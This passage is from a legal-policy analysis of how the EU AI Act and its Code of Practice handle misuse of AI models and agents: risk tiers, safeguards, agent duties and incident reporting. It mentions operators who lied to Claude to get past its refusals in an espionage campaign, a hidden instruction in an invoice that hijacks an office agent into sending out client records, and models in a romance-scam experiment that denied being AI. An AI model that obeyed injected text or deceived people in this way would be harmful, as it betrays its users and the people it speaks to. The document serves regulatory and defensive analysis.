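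A developer can stay outside the Act's scope by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm in Singapore that sold an agent built on such a model in Spain could take on duties meant for a large laboratory, without the laboratory's training records. The rule makes a provider responsible for the model in commercial products, but it doesn't stop an attacker from downloading the model.

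### Who has signed the safety chapter

The Code of Practice has a separate chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only this chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the early signatories, which matters because Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models.

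A provider that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55. The European Commission expects non-signatories to show by other means that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't prove that a company's safeguards work.

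## How model providers must assess and reduce the risk of misuse

Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out the duties of providers of models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice turns these duties into a process that ends in a decision on whether to release the model, but leaves each provider to propose how much risk is acceptable.

### What Article 55 requires

Three of the four duties in Article 55(1) concern prevention. The wording below follows *Article 55*, an online copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

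- **Point (a): evaluation.** A provider must "perform model evaluation" with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- **Point (b): risk reduction.** A provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources. The duty covers risks from the model's development, supply and use, so it extends to what criminals do with it.
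- **Point (d): security.** A provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The aim is to stop attackers from stealing or tampering with the model.

Point (c) deals with serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) matters because words such as "adequate" are imprecise. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard will be presumed to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code already creates this presumption, but Article 55(2) attaches it only to harmonised standards. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

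The Code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which bind only the companies that sign. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code in July 2026, shortly before the Commission could start enforcing the duties.

A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework also sets out who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Without this division, the team that wants to release a model might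 also be the only one judging its safety.

### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".
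- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Loss of control mainly concerns unprompted harm. The other three cover misuse.

The Code's description of cyber offence comes close to defining uplift. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which would increase the number of attackers, and significantly increasing the impact they could have. It also mentions finding weaknesses automatically, writing exploits and scaling up attacks. A provider therefore can't dismiss the risk just because its model produces no new kind of attack. The 2025 espionage group, for instance, gained mainly from the amount of work Claude could do.

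On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning on "systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models". The Board acted under financial law, so its warning doesn't interpret the AI Act, but a provider would now find it hard to argue that cyberattacks can't affect the wider market.

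For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve unskilled criminals using an agent against hundreds of small companies, and another a state-backed group attacking a power grid. Under the Code, the provider decides how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, considering dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

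### Analysing the risk

The provider then analyses each risk in five ways, which can overlap:

1. It collects information that isn't specific to its own model, such as records of past incidents and the abilities of competing models.
2. It tests the model.
3. It works out the paths by which the model's abilities could lead to harm.
4. It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
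5. It monitors the model after release.

Anthropic's published account of the espionage campaign, for example, is evidence that OpenAI and Google should consider as well.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the appendices, which contain the detailed rules on testing. Testers must work with the model at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario would. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model can do. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

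Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the provider searched early but found nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code lists human uplift studies as a possible method, alongside benchmarks and simulations, but doesn't require them. A provider could therefore assess cyber offence without measuring how much its model helps a person. This is a weakness because the trial by Yu and colleagues found that people working with an agent got into parts of a network that the agent never reached alone.

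A provider can estimate risk in numbers or words. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of a major attack at 5–10% and the damage at €1–2 billion. The expected damage is then between €50 million (0.05 × €1 billion) and €200 million (0.10 × €2 billion) a year. Under the Code, the provider could instead write "unlikely" and "high impact". Using words is more honest when there is little evidence, but the AI Office then has difficulty comparing risks between companies.

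### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The framework also describes the safeguards that each tier would require. An invented provider might set these tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do unaided | Safeguards |
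|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve isolated hacking exercises | Refusals and filters |
| 2 | Take over a small, weakly defended network in at least half of its attempts | Account monitoring as well |
| 3 | Take over a well-defended network in at least half of its attempts | Access only for vetted users as well |

The provider then adds a safety margin. Suppose the model takes over a well-defended network in 40% of its attempts, and better software and tools raised the scores of the provider's earlier models by up to 15 percentage points after release. The provider therefore treats the result as 55% and applies the safeguards for tier 3. If tier 3 is the highest tier defined so far, the provider must also define a fourth.

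Gardhouse and colleagues say the safety margin makes providers plan for harms that are unlikely but severe. The Code's text ties the margin more closely to the uncertainty that a model's abilities may improve, tests may have missed something, and safeguards may fail. Unlikely but severe harms affect the decision mainly through the estimates of probability and severity.

A signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It then adds safeguards and reassesses the risks.

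Reaching a high tier therefore doesn't automatically prevent a release, because the provider can argue that its safeguards bring the risk back to an acceptable level. Providers also define the tiers themselves, and one under commercial pressure has an incentive to set them leniently. It must justify its tiers to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common threshold for the Office to check them against. Gardhouse and colleagues warn more generally that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the limits on agents.

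### Adding safeguards

Safeguards must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. The Code gives examples, including:

- removing certain material from the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- giving access in stages, starting with vetted users;
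- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk.

No item on the list is compulsory, so a provider can use other measures that work. The provider must test whether its safeguards work as intended, whether anyone has defeated them, and whether they are likely to become less effective. If the decision to release a model depends heavily on one safeguard, the provider must test that safeguard more thoroughly.

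Safeguards against cyber offence are hard to design because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. A model that can find a flaw in a program can also help the program's developer repair it. The Code encourages targeted safeguards that reduce a danger without removing useful abilities, and acknowledges that these take more technical effort than broader ones. A provider might, for example, let verified security teams use functions that it blocks for everyone else.

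### Protecting the model from theft

Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it outside the provider's control. Signatories to the Code must therefore define which attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who have substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

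State-backed groups may have far more money. The Code covers them only through the phrase "other expected threat actors", but a leading AI company would find it hard to argue that it did not expect them.

To meet its goal, a provider must do the following, or something equally effective:

- keep a register of every place where it stores the parameters;
- encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit;
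- limit who can reach them, and check those permissions at least every six months;
- run background checks on staff who could gain access;
- isolate the model so that it can't copy itself out;
- test its defences with simulated attacks, and keep a security team to respond to alerts.

The commitment ends once the provider publishes the parameters, because they can no longer be stolen. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so a closed model could qualify for this exemption within a year of its release. The exemption is sensible if the open model is better at everything. But a closed model that is less capable overall might still be unusually good at hacking, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare the two models.

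### Repeating the process

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the process in the chapter as a cycle that providers repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. Providers must complete the full process before releasing a model. They also run lighter tests throughout the model's life at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gets a new group of users.

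Before release, the provider also sends the AI Office a report on the model. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with what the model can do when testers draw out its full abilities. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the Office can examine more than the scores.

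After release, the provider can learn about misuse from customers, public forums, known malware and breaches of its terms. It must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to a reference model. It reviews its whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

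### Whether mass fraud is a systemic risk

The Code's list of four risks doesn't mention fraud. If mass fraud falls under one of them, every signatory must assess it and define tiers for it. Otherwise, a provider has to deal with it under Article 55 only if it meets the general definition of systemic risk.

Cyber offence covers fraud that depends on sophisticated break-ins, such as a campaign that takes over company email accounts to redirect payments, but not a romance scam in which victims send the money themselves.

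Harmful manipulation is a better fit for scams. A scam network that talks to thousands of people under false names distorts their behaviour through deception. The Code gives particular weight to conversations with many turns and to people who can't reasonably detect the influence, both of which are typical of romance scams. The words "targeting large populations" are harder to apply. Read literally, they cover a gang that writes to a million strangers. But the Code also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, which suggests that it was written mainly with political manipulation in mind.

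Gardhouse and colleagues say that the four risks cover agent misuse for large-scale scams, but they don't explain which risk applies. Their reading is reasonable for agents that hold long, personalised conversations with many victims, but less convincing for bulk phishing that sends everyone the same message.

A provider that rejected this reading would still have to consider Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. The Code derives three essential conditions from it:

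1. **The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.** This is the hardest condition for fraud to meet. Scammers were already using ordinary chatbots in 2025, and models well behind the leaders can write a persuasive email. An agent that can run thousands of false identities for months without losing track of them might depend more on advanced abilities.
2. **The risk has a significant impact on the EU market.** The impact can come from the model's reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Total fraud losses could be large enough, but the FBI's American figures can't settle that for the EU.
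3. **The impact can spread at scale across the value chain**, meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. Fraud could meet this condition if many products carried the same model and gave scammers the same ability.

The independent experts who led the drafting take a narrow view of the first condition. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they ask the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI capabilities. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. On their view, most of today's fraud would fall outside the general definition because criminals can commit it with older models.

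Gardhouse and colleagues note considerable uncertainty about the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), including whether all its conditions must hold at once. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category. This flexibility lets the Commission respond to new kinds of misuse, but it also lets a provider conclude, with some justification, that ordinary scams are not its responsibility.

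Large-scale scams run by conversational agents are probably best read as harmful manipulation, and simple bulk fraud as outside Article 55. The first reading depends on the AI Office or the courts accepting that many separate victims are a "large population".

### What the Code requires for agents

The chapter applies to models, not to complete AI systems. But signatories must consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what other software people will connect to the model and how much computing power it will have when it runs. On its help desk, the European Commission lists the passages most relevant to agents, which fall under three headings.

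**Sources of risk.** A provider must consider the model's ability to operate autonomously and plan over long periods, its access to tools, the level of human oversight, and its interactions with other AI systems. Two versions of one model can therefore carry different risks if one only answers questions and the other can run programs.

**Testing with tools.** Evaluations must match the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools and supporting software around it. A provider must consider its own planned products. It must also consider set-ups it knows people already use with similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model. A provider that tested its model only with single questions about hacking would probably breach this rule, because Anthropic has described a framework for espionage and programs like CyberStrikeAI are openly available.

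**Safeguards at agent level.** The Code suggests techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as identifiers that show which model an agent runs on, special protocols for communication between agents, and tools for monitoring incidents. An identifier could help a website trace an abusive agent to the company that supplies its model. However, the Code offers these only as examples and doesn't explain how to build them or when they are necessary.

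*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls on the AI Office to clarify how far providers must go in assessing the "foreseeable" use of their models in agents. It also calls on the Office to clarify whether providers are responsible for harm that arises only when several agents interact and no single output is harmful. The second question already arises in practice, since attackers' systems divide the work among dozens of agents.

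### What providers do in practice

Providers combine several measures, each of which works at a different point:

| Measure | What it acts on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The request the model is answering | The model often can't verify the user's purpose |
| Filters | Text entering or leaving the model | Attacks and legitimate security work can look alike |
| Account monitoring | Patterns of activity over time | Detection may come after an attack has begun |
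| Account bans | Users the provider has caught | A ban covers one company's service, not other models |
| Identity checks | People asking for access | A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions |
| Restricted release | The group allowed to use a powerful model | Comparable models may soon be available elsewhere |

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 instead of releasing it to everyone. Restricting a model reduces the number of possible attackers and makes each user easier to monitor. If the first users include companies that maintain important software, those companies can also find and fix flaws before criminals get a similarly capable tool.

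That advantage is temporary. About seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rivalled Anthropic's later Mythos 5 in cyber tests. Seven months is enough to repair many flaws, but only if the companies responsible receive access or warnings early and their customers install the updates. Restriction also disadvantages everyone outside the chosen group, including small security firms that could have used the model for defence.

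A provider that wants to recognise an attack spread over several days has to keep and analyse records of what its customers do, even though most of them have done nothing wrong. The Code suggests logging methods that protect privacy, but leaves the provider to decide how much to keep.

### Long chains of harmless-looking steps

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that many conventional safeguards work poorly against the misuse of agents. Refusals and content filters work best when a user makes one openly harmful request, such as for instructions to build an illegal weapon. But an agent can cause harm through a long series of actions with different tools, or together with other agents, even if each action looks innocent. For example, a thief may list the services on a network as reconnaissance, but the network's owner may do the same for routine maintenance.

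A filter that judges each step separately is a poor solution because its false alarms add up. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless steps has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If every alarm stopped the work, the agent would be almost useless for long tasks. The provider would have to make the filter more lenient, and would then miss more of the steps that belong to real attacks.

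Gardhouse and colleagues are also sceptical of outside evaluations, because these happen at intervals while misuse may develop over a long period. They find restricted and staged release more promising. But once a customer has access, these measures give the provider no control over how the customer builds the model into an agent.

Claude's training failed to stop the espionage operators, and safety filters failed to stop romance-baiting, which supports much of this criticism. But the espionage campaign also shows that a provider can recognise a long attack by looking at an account's activity as a whole, although Anthropic did so only after the operators had entered some organisations.

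The Code also defines the provider's duty by its result, an acceptable level of risk, so providers aren't limited to judging single requests. If filters can't achieve that level for an agent that works for days, the provider must add something that can, such as monitoring whole sessions, or restrict the model. The criticism is therefore strongest as a complaint about missing guidance, because the Code makes clear that long chains of actions matter but doesn't describe an adequate defence against them.

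### The case for acting on the model

Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless see good reasons to place the main duties on model providers. Providers decide when to release a new ability and who may use it. They also have more expertise and money than most firms that build agents. If a provider trains its model not to produce certain material, thousands of agent developers don't each have to build the same safeguard, and the protection doesn't depend on the least careful developer.

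Misuse adds another reason, because attackers often build their own agents. When they do, no law-abiding agent company is involved, so the model's provider may be the only business able to intervene. A provider that serves many customers can also notice the same pattern in several accounts, which a firm that sees only its own agent would miss.

A model provider often can't tell whether an agent's action is legitimate. If a billing agent opens a thousand customer records, the company that built it may know at once that something is wrong, while the model provider sees only a request to read a database. The builder also chooses the agent's tools and permissions, and can require a person to approve payments or large data transfers. A strong defence therefore needs safeguards on both the model and the agent, because they catch different things.

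The AI Act makes model providers much more responsible for preventing misuse than agent providers. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, only model providers must address the risk that people will misuse agents for attacks, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. This is largely accurate for break-ins but slightly overstated in general, because the Commission also expects suppliers of AI systems to guard against the manipulation that Article 5 prohibits. A firm that sells an agent with powerful tools may be the first to see an attack, but Article 55 doesn't require it to look for one unless it is also the model's provider.

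## Duties of companies that build or run agents

Suppose a software firm in Dublin builds an office agent on another company's model and sells it by subscription. The agent answers email, makes phone calls, fills in forms and moves files. An accountancy practice in Lyon uses it to chase unpaid invoices. One criminal misuses the agent by buying a subscription and ordering it to run a scam. Another hijacks the accountants' agent by emailing them an invoice with a hidden instruction, which makes the agent send her their client records.

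Under the AI Act, the Dublin firm is the provider of an AI system and the accountants are its deployer. Their duties depend mainly on whether the agent is high-risk.

### When a general-purpose agent is high-risk

An office agent isn't a regulated product, so it is high-risk only if its intended purpose falls within one of the eight sensitive areas. The Act doesn't make clear how this test applies to an agent that can do almost any office task. The provider might declare that the agent isn't intended for sensitive uses, regardless of how customers use it.

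The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, reject that approach. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses. If the Dublin firm's terms forbid screening job applicants but its website shows the agent ranking CVs, the agent is high-risk. It probably isn't high-risk if all the firm's materials clearly limit it to correspondence, invoices and filing.

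The draft isn't binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted it as of early December.

A provider can also argue that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk. It must document that assessment before release, and the authorities can ask to see it.

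None of these tests measures how useful an agent would be to a criminal. The office agent could be classed as high-risk for ranking job applicants, but not for being able to send thousands of deceptive emails. An agent sold to security firms for penetration testing would be much more useful to an intruder, but its purpose doesn't normally fall within a sensitive area.

### When a customer becomes the provider

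Under Article 25, a customer can take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on such a system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the accountants set their invoicing agent to rank job applicants, they become the provider of a high-risk system. The scammer doesn't become one by using an agent for fraud, because fraud isn't one of the high-risk purposes.

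In such a case, the European Union's Digital Omnibus would require the Dublin firm, as the original provider, to give the accountants adequate technical documentation, tell them about the agent's known limitations and failures, and let them test it. The firm has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. A customer that ignores this restriction could then be responsible for a system it barely understands.

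### Foreseeable misuse and risk management

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as any use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't mention intent, so it can cover fraud as well as an employee's misunderstanding of the instructions. The Dublin firm would struggle to argue that a scam was unforeseeable, because so many cases have been published.

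Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision, sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that emerge from monitoring the system after release.
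4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1.

Read literally, this requires a provider to evaluate the risk of misuse but not to reduce it, because step 4 refers only to step 1. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that. The Act's recital on risk management, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to foreseeable misuse and says providers should adopt the most appropriate measures. aai-institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, also reads Article 9 as covering use by a malicious actor, but discusses only assessing that risk.

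Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Dublin firm could limit how many strangers the agent contacts in a day or require a person to approve payments. It can't stop a scammer from switching to another product.

Articles 9 and 15 don't apply until December 2027 in the eight sensitive areas and August 2028 for regulated products. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the delayed technical standards to address agents explicitly, including how a person can oversee an agent whose actions may be impossible to undo.

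### Why Article 15 fits hijacking better than misuse

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The two criminals in the example fit this wording very differently:

| Element | Sender of the invoice | Subscriber running a scam |
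|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised third party | Yes, she has no right to instruct the accountants' agent | Probably not, since he has his own account |
| Alters use, outputs or performance | Yes, the agent sends out files instead of processing an invoice | Arguably, since he changes what the agent is used for |
| Exploits a vulnerability | Yes, the agent mistakes text for an instruction | Not if the agent simply obeys him |

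Some cases may meet only one of Article 15(5)'s two conditions, that the user is unauthorised and that they exploit a weakness in the system. A thief who uses a stolen account is unauthorised but may have exploited a careless customer rather than a flaw in the agent. A subscriber who lies to the agent about the work's purpose, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude, exploits a weakness but has permission to use the service. A court might decide that this permission doesn't extend to crime. Even then, Article 15(5) would not clearly cover an agent that carries out a criminal's plain order because its provider never built it to refuse.

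Gardhouse and colleagues interpret Article 15 more broadly. In their view, a robust system keeps working as intended even when its own users try to bypass its safeguards. Article 15(4) gives this reading some support because it requires resilience to errors and faults that arise when a system interacts with people. But an agent that runs a scam exactly as ordered hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

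Article 15(5) also lists specific kinds of attack, such as tampering with training data. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the list reflects older threats and omits indirect prompt injection. Their criticism of the drafting is fair, but the gap may be small in practice because the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could cover hidden instructions, and the general duty to resist attacks isn't limited to the list.

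A high-risk agent can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Nannini and colleagues note that providers of agents can have duties under that law, data protection law and the AI Act at the same time. The Dublin firm may therefore have to protect its agent from attackers even if the agent isn't high-risk.

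### What the business using the agent owes

If an agent is high-risk, Article 26 requires the company deploying it to take technical and organisational measures to use it according to the provider's instructions. The company must also monitor the agent and keep logs. The provider's instructions must describe the expected level of security and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could affect that level.

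These duties help against hijacking. If the instructions warn about hidden commands, for example, the accountants can prevent the agent from sending client files to new addresses without approval. The duties do little about the scammer, who is the deployer of his own copy of the agent and does not intend to follow the instructions.

If an agent isn't high-risk, its deployers have almost no duties concerning misuse. Article 4 requires them to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the Digital Omnibus it no longer requires them to ensure that this understanding reaches a sufficient level. Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act imposes so few duties on deployers, who decide which tools and permissions an agent gets.

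### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its duties, three of which concern impersonation:

- **Disclosure:** providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
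- **Marking:** providers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect.
- **Labelling:** deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

All three duties now apply, even to systems released before August 2026.

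The European Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. When the Dublin firm's agent phones a customer about an unpaid invoice, it should say that it is an AI acting for the accountants. A provider that can't predict when its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely.

A provider can't avoid the disclosure duty just because a person could step in, but the duty doesn't cover messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. So it would apply to the fake dating apps that used Claude to hold thousands of conversations, but generally not to scam workers who edit ChatGPT's drafts and send them by hand.

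The labelling duty doesn't apply to purely personal use. One of the Commission's examples is a private person who shares deepfakes on social media. The system's provider must still mark the content, so a deepfake can remain detectable if it spreads beyond its first audience.

### What disclosure adds when the offender ignores it

Article 50 can help even though scammers won't label their deepfakes and propagandists won't admit that an AI wrote their news, because the disclosure and marking duties fall on the companies that supply the tools. If the Dublin firm's agent always discloses on the phone that it is an AI, a scammer who wants it to pass for a human must disable that feature or find another agent. Marks could also help a journalist check a suspicious recording, or a platform find synthetic images. Platforms that only distribute such content have no duties under Article 50, but the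 Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

Article 50's disclosure duty protects people less when offenders build their own agents. The article covers AI systems, not models, so a scammer who connects a model to a phone line becomes the provider responsible for disclosure. The model's developer isn't bound by Article 50, although the Commission encourages developers to build in marking and says it can form part of their systemic-risk measures. In the romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the models denied being AI. If a criminal had built the same agent, the criminal would have had the duty under Article 50 to prevent those denials.

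Marking could also give people false confidence. If most lawful tools mark their output, people may assume that an unmarked recording is real, when it may have come from a tool that doesn't comply. Content that is correctly labelled as AI-generated can also still deceive people about things other than its origin.

Article 50 is therefore more useful against people who misuse mainstream products than against well-equipped impostors. It does not address computer break-ins that involve no contact with people.

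### Who should carry the burden

The table shows the main duties relevant to misuse and hijacking in the example:

| Company | Whether or not the agent is high-risk | Additional duties if it is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if its model is classified as having them | Agree in writing what information and access the agent's provider needs |
| Dublin firm | Disclose and mark AI output; avoid supplying a prohibited system | Manage risks, resist attacks and provide instructions |
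| Accountants | Label deepfakes and certain published text | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent and keep logs |

If the agent isn't high-risk and the model isn't classified as having systemic risk, the AI Act doesn't require any of these companies to stop people from using the agent for break-ins. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. The developer of a freely licensed hacking agent may therefore have no duty under the Act to prevent its misuse, even if criminals use it regularly.

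The main argument for placing most of the burden on model providers is that they have the expertise and reach to protect many products at once. This also spares small companies from planning for every crime. A firm whose agent can only sort invoices would gain little from a duty to assess the risk of cyberattacks. Gardhouse and colleagues add that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted responsibility for risks to users who had little control over those risks. Concentrating duties on model providers helps prevent this.

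A model provider can't foresee every danger that arises once someone connects its model to particular tools and data. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that risk management has to continue after deployment. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, call for oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, where software coordinates an agent's work across different systems. They are concerned with agents that interact in unintended ways, but their argument also applies to misuse, because a harmful plan can be visible at that layer even when no single request to the model reveals it.

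Open-weight models strengthen this objection. If the Dublin firm runs such a model on its own servers, the model's developer can't see the scammer's activity or close his account. The Dublin firm can do both, but outside the high-risk categories, the Act gives it no general duty to look for misuse.

Concentrating duties on the model provider works best when attackers build their own agents on a model that its provider hosts, and worst when they subscribe to a powerful ready-made agent that runs on an open-weight model. Lawmakers could address the second case without classifying every agent as high-risk. The 2026 bans on sexual images already require providers of ordinary systems to have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to correct misuse they learn about. A similar duty for agents that can attack computer networks would apply to the companies best placed to notice an attack,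 but not to the maker of a simple invoicing tool.

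## Incident reporting, investigations and fines

When safeguards against misuse fail, the AI Act relies on providers of models with systemic risk to report serious harm, and on the European Commission to investigate those providers and, if necessary, fine them. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had used them only to ask for information. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins that their own agents had carried out during tests, not about attacks by criminals.

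### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

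- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission (2025) quotes this definition in draft guidance on high-risk systems, whose providers will have a separate reporting duty, but that guidance doesn't deal with incidents involving general-purpose models. For those, the main source of detail is the Code of Practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* that even the Code doesn't settle the criteria for reporting an incident. It does set deadlines for a first report, which the law firm BCLP and artificialintelligenceact.eu both describe:

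| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Article 3(49) doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it must report a breach only if the breach leads to one of the four harms the article does list.

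### What a report contains

Signatories' reports must state when the incident happened, what harm it caused and to whom, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the underlying cause and the corrective measures (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

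While an incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Resolving an incident means repairing the harm where possible and assessing and reducing the related systemic risks. A provider that discovers several similar incidents within the reporting period can report them together, which would help if one gang had used many accounts. The provider must keep its records for at least five years.

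Signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report them. This is especially important for open-weight models, which the provider can't monitor.

A provider may worry that a frank report will be used against it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. A report that explains how an attacker got past the safeguards could still give the Commission a reason to ask why they were so weak.

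### Whether a criminal's attack counts

The 2025 espionage campaign, in which a group used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, is a good test of the definition. Models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, so suppose the same attack happened today with a newer model.

The operators' criminal intent doesn't exclude the attack from the definition. Article 3(49) covers any "incident", not only malfunctions, and doesn't limit who may have caused it. The Code also defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors".

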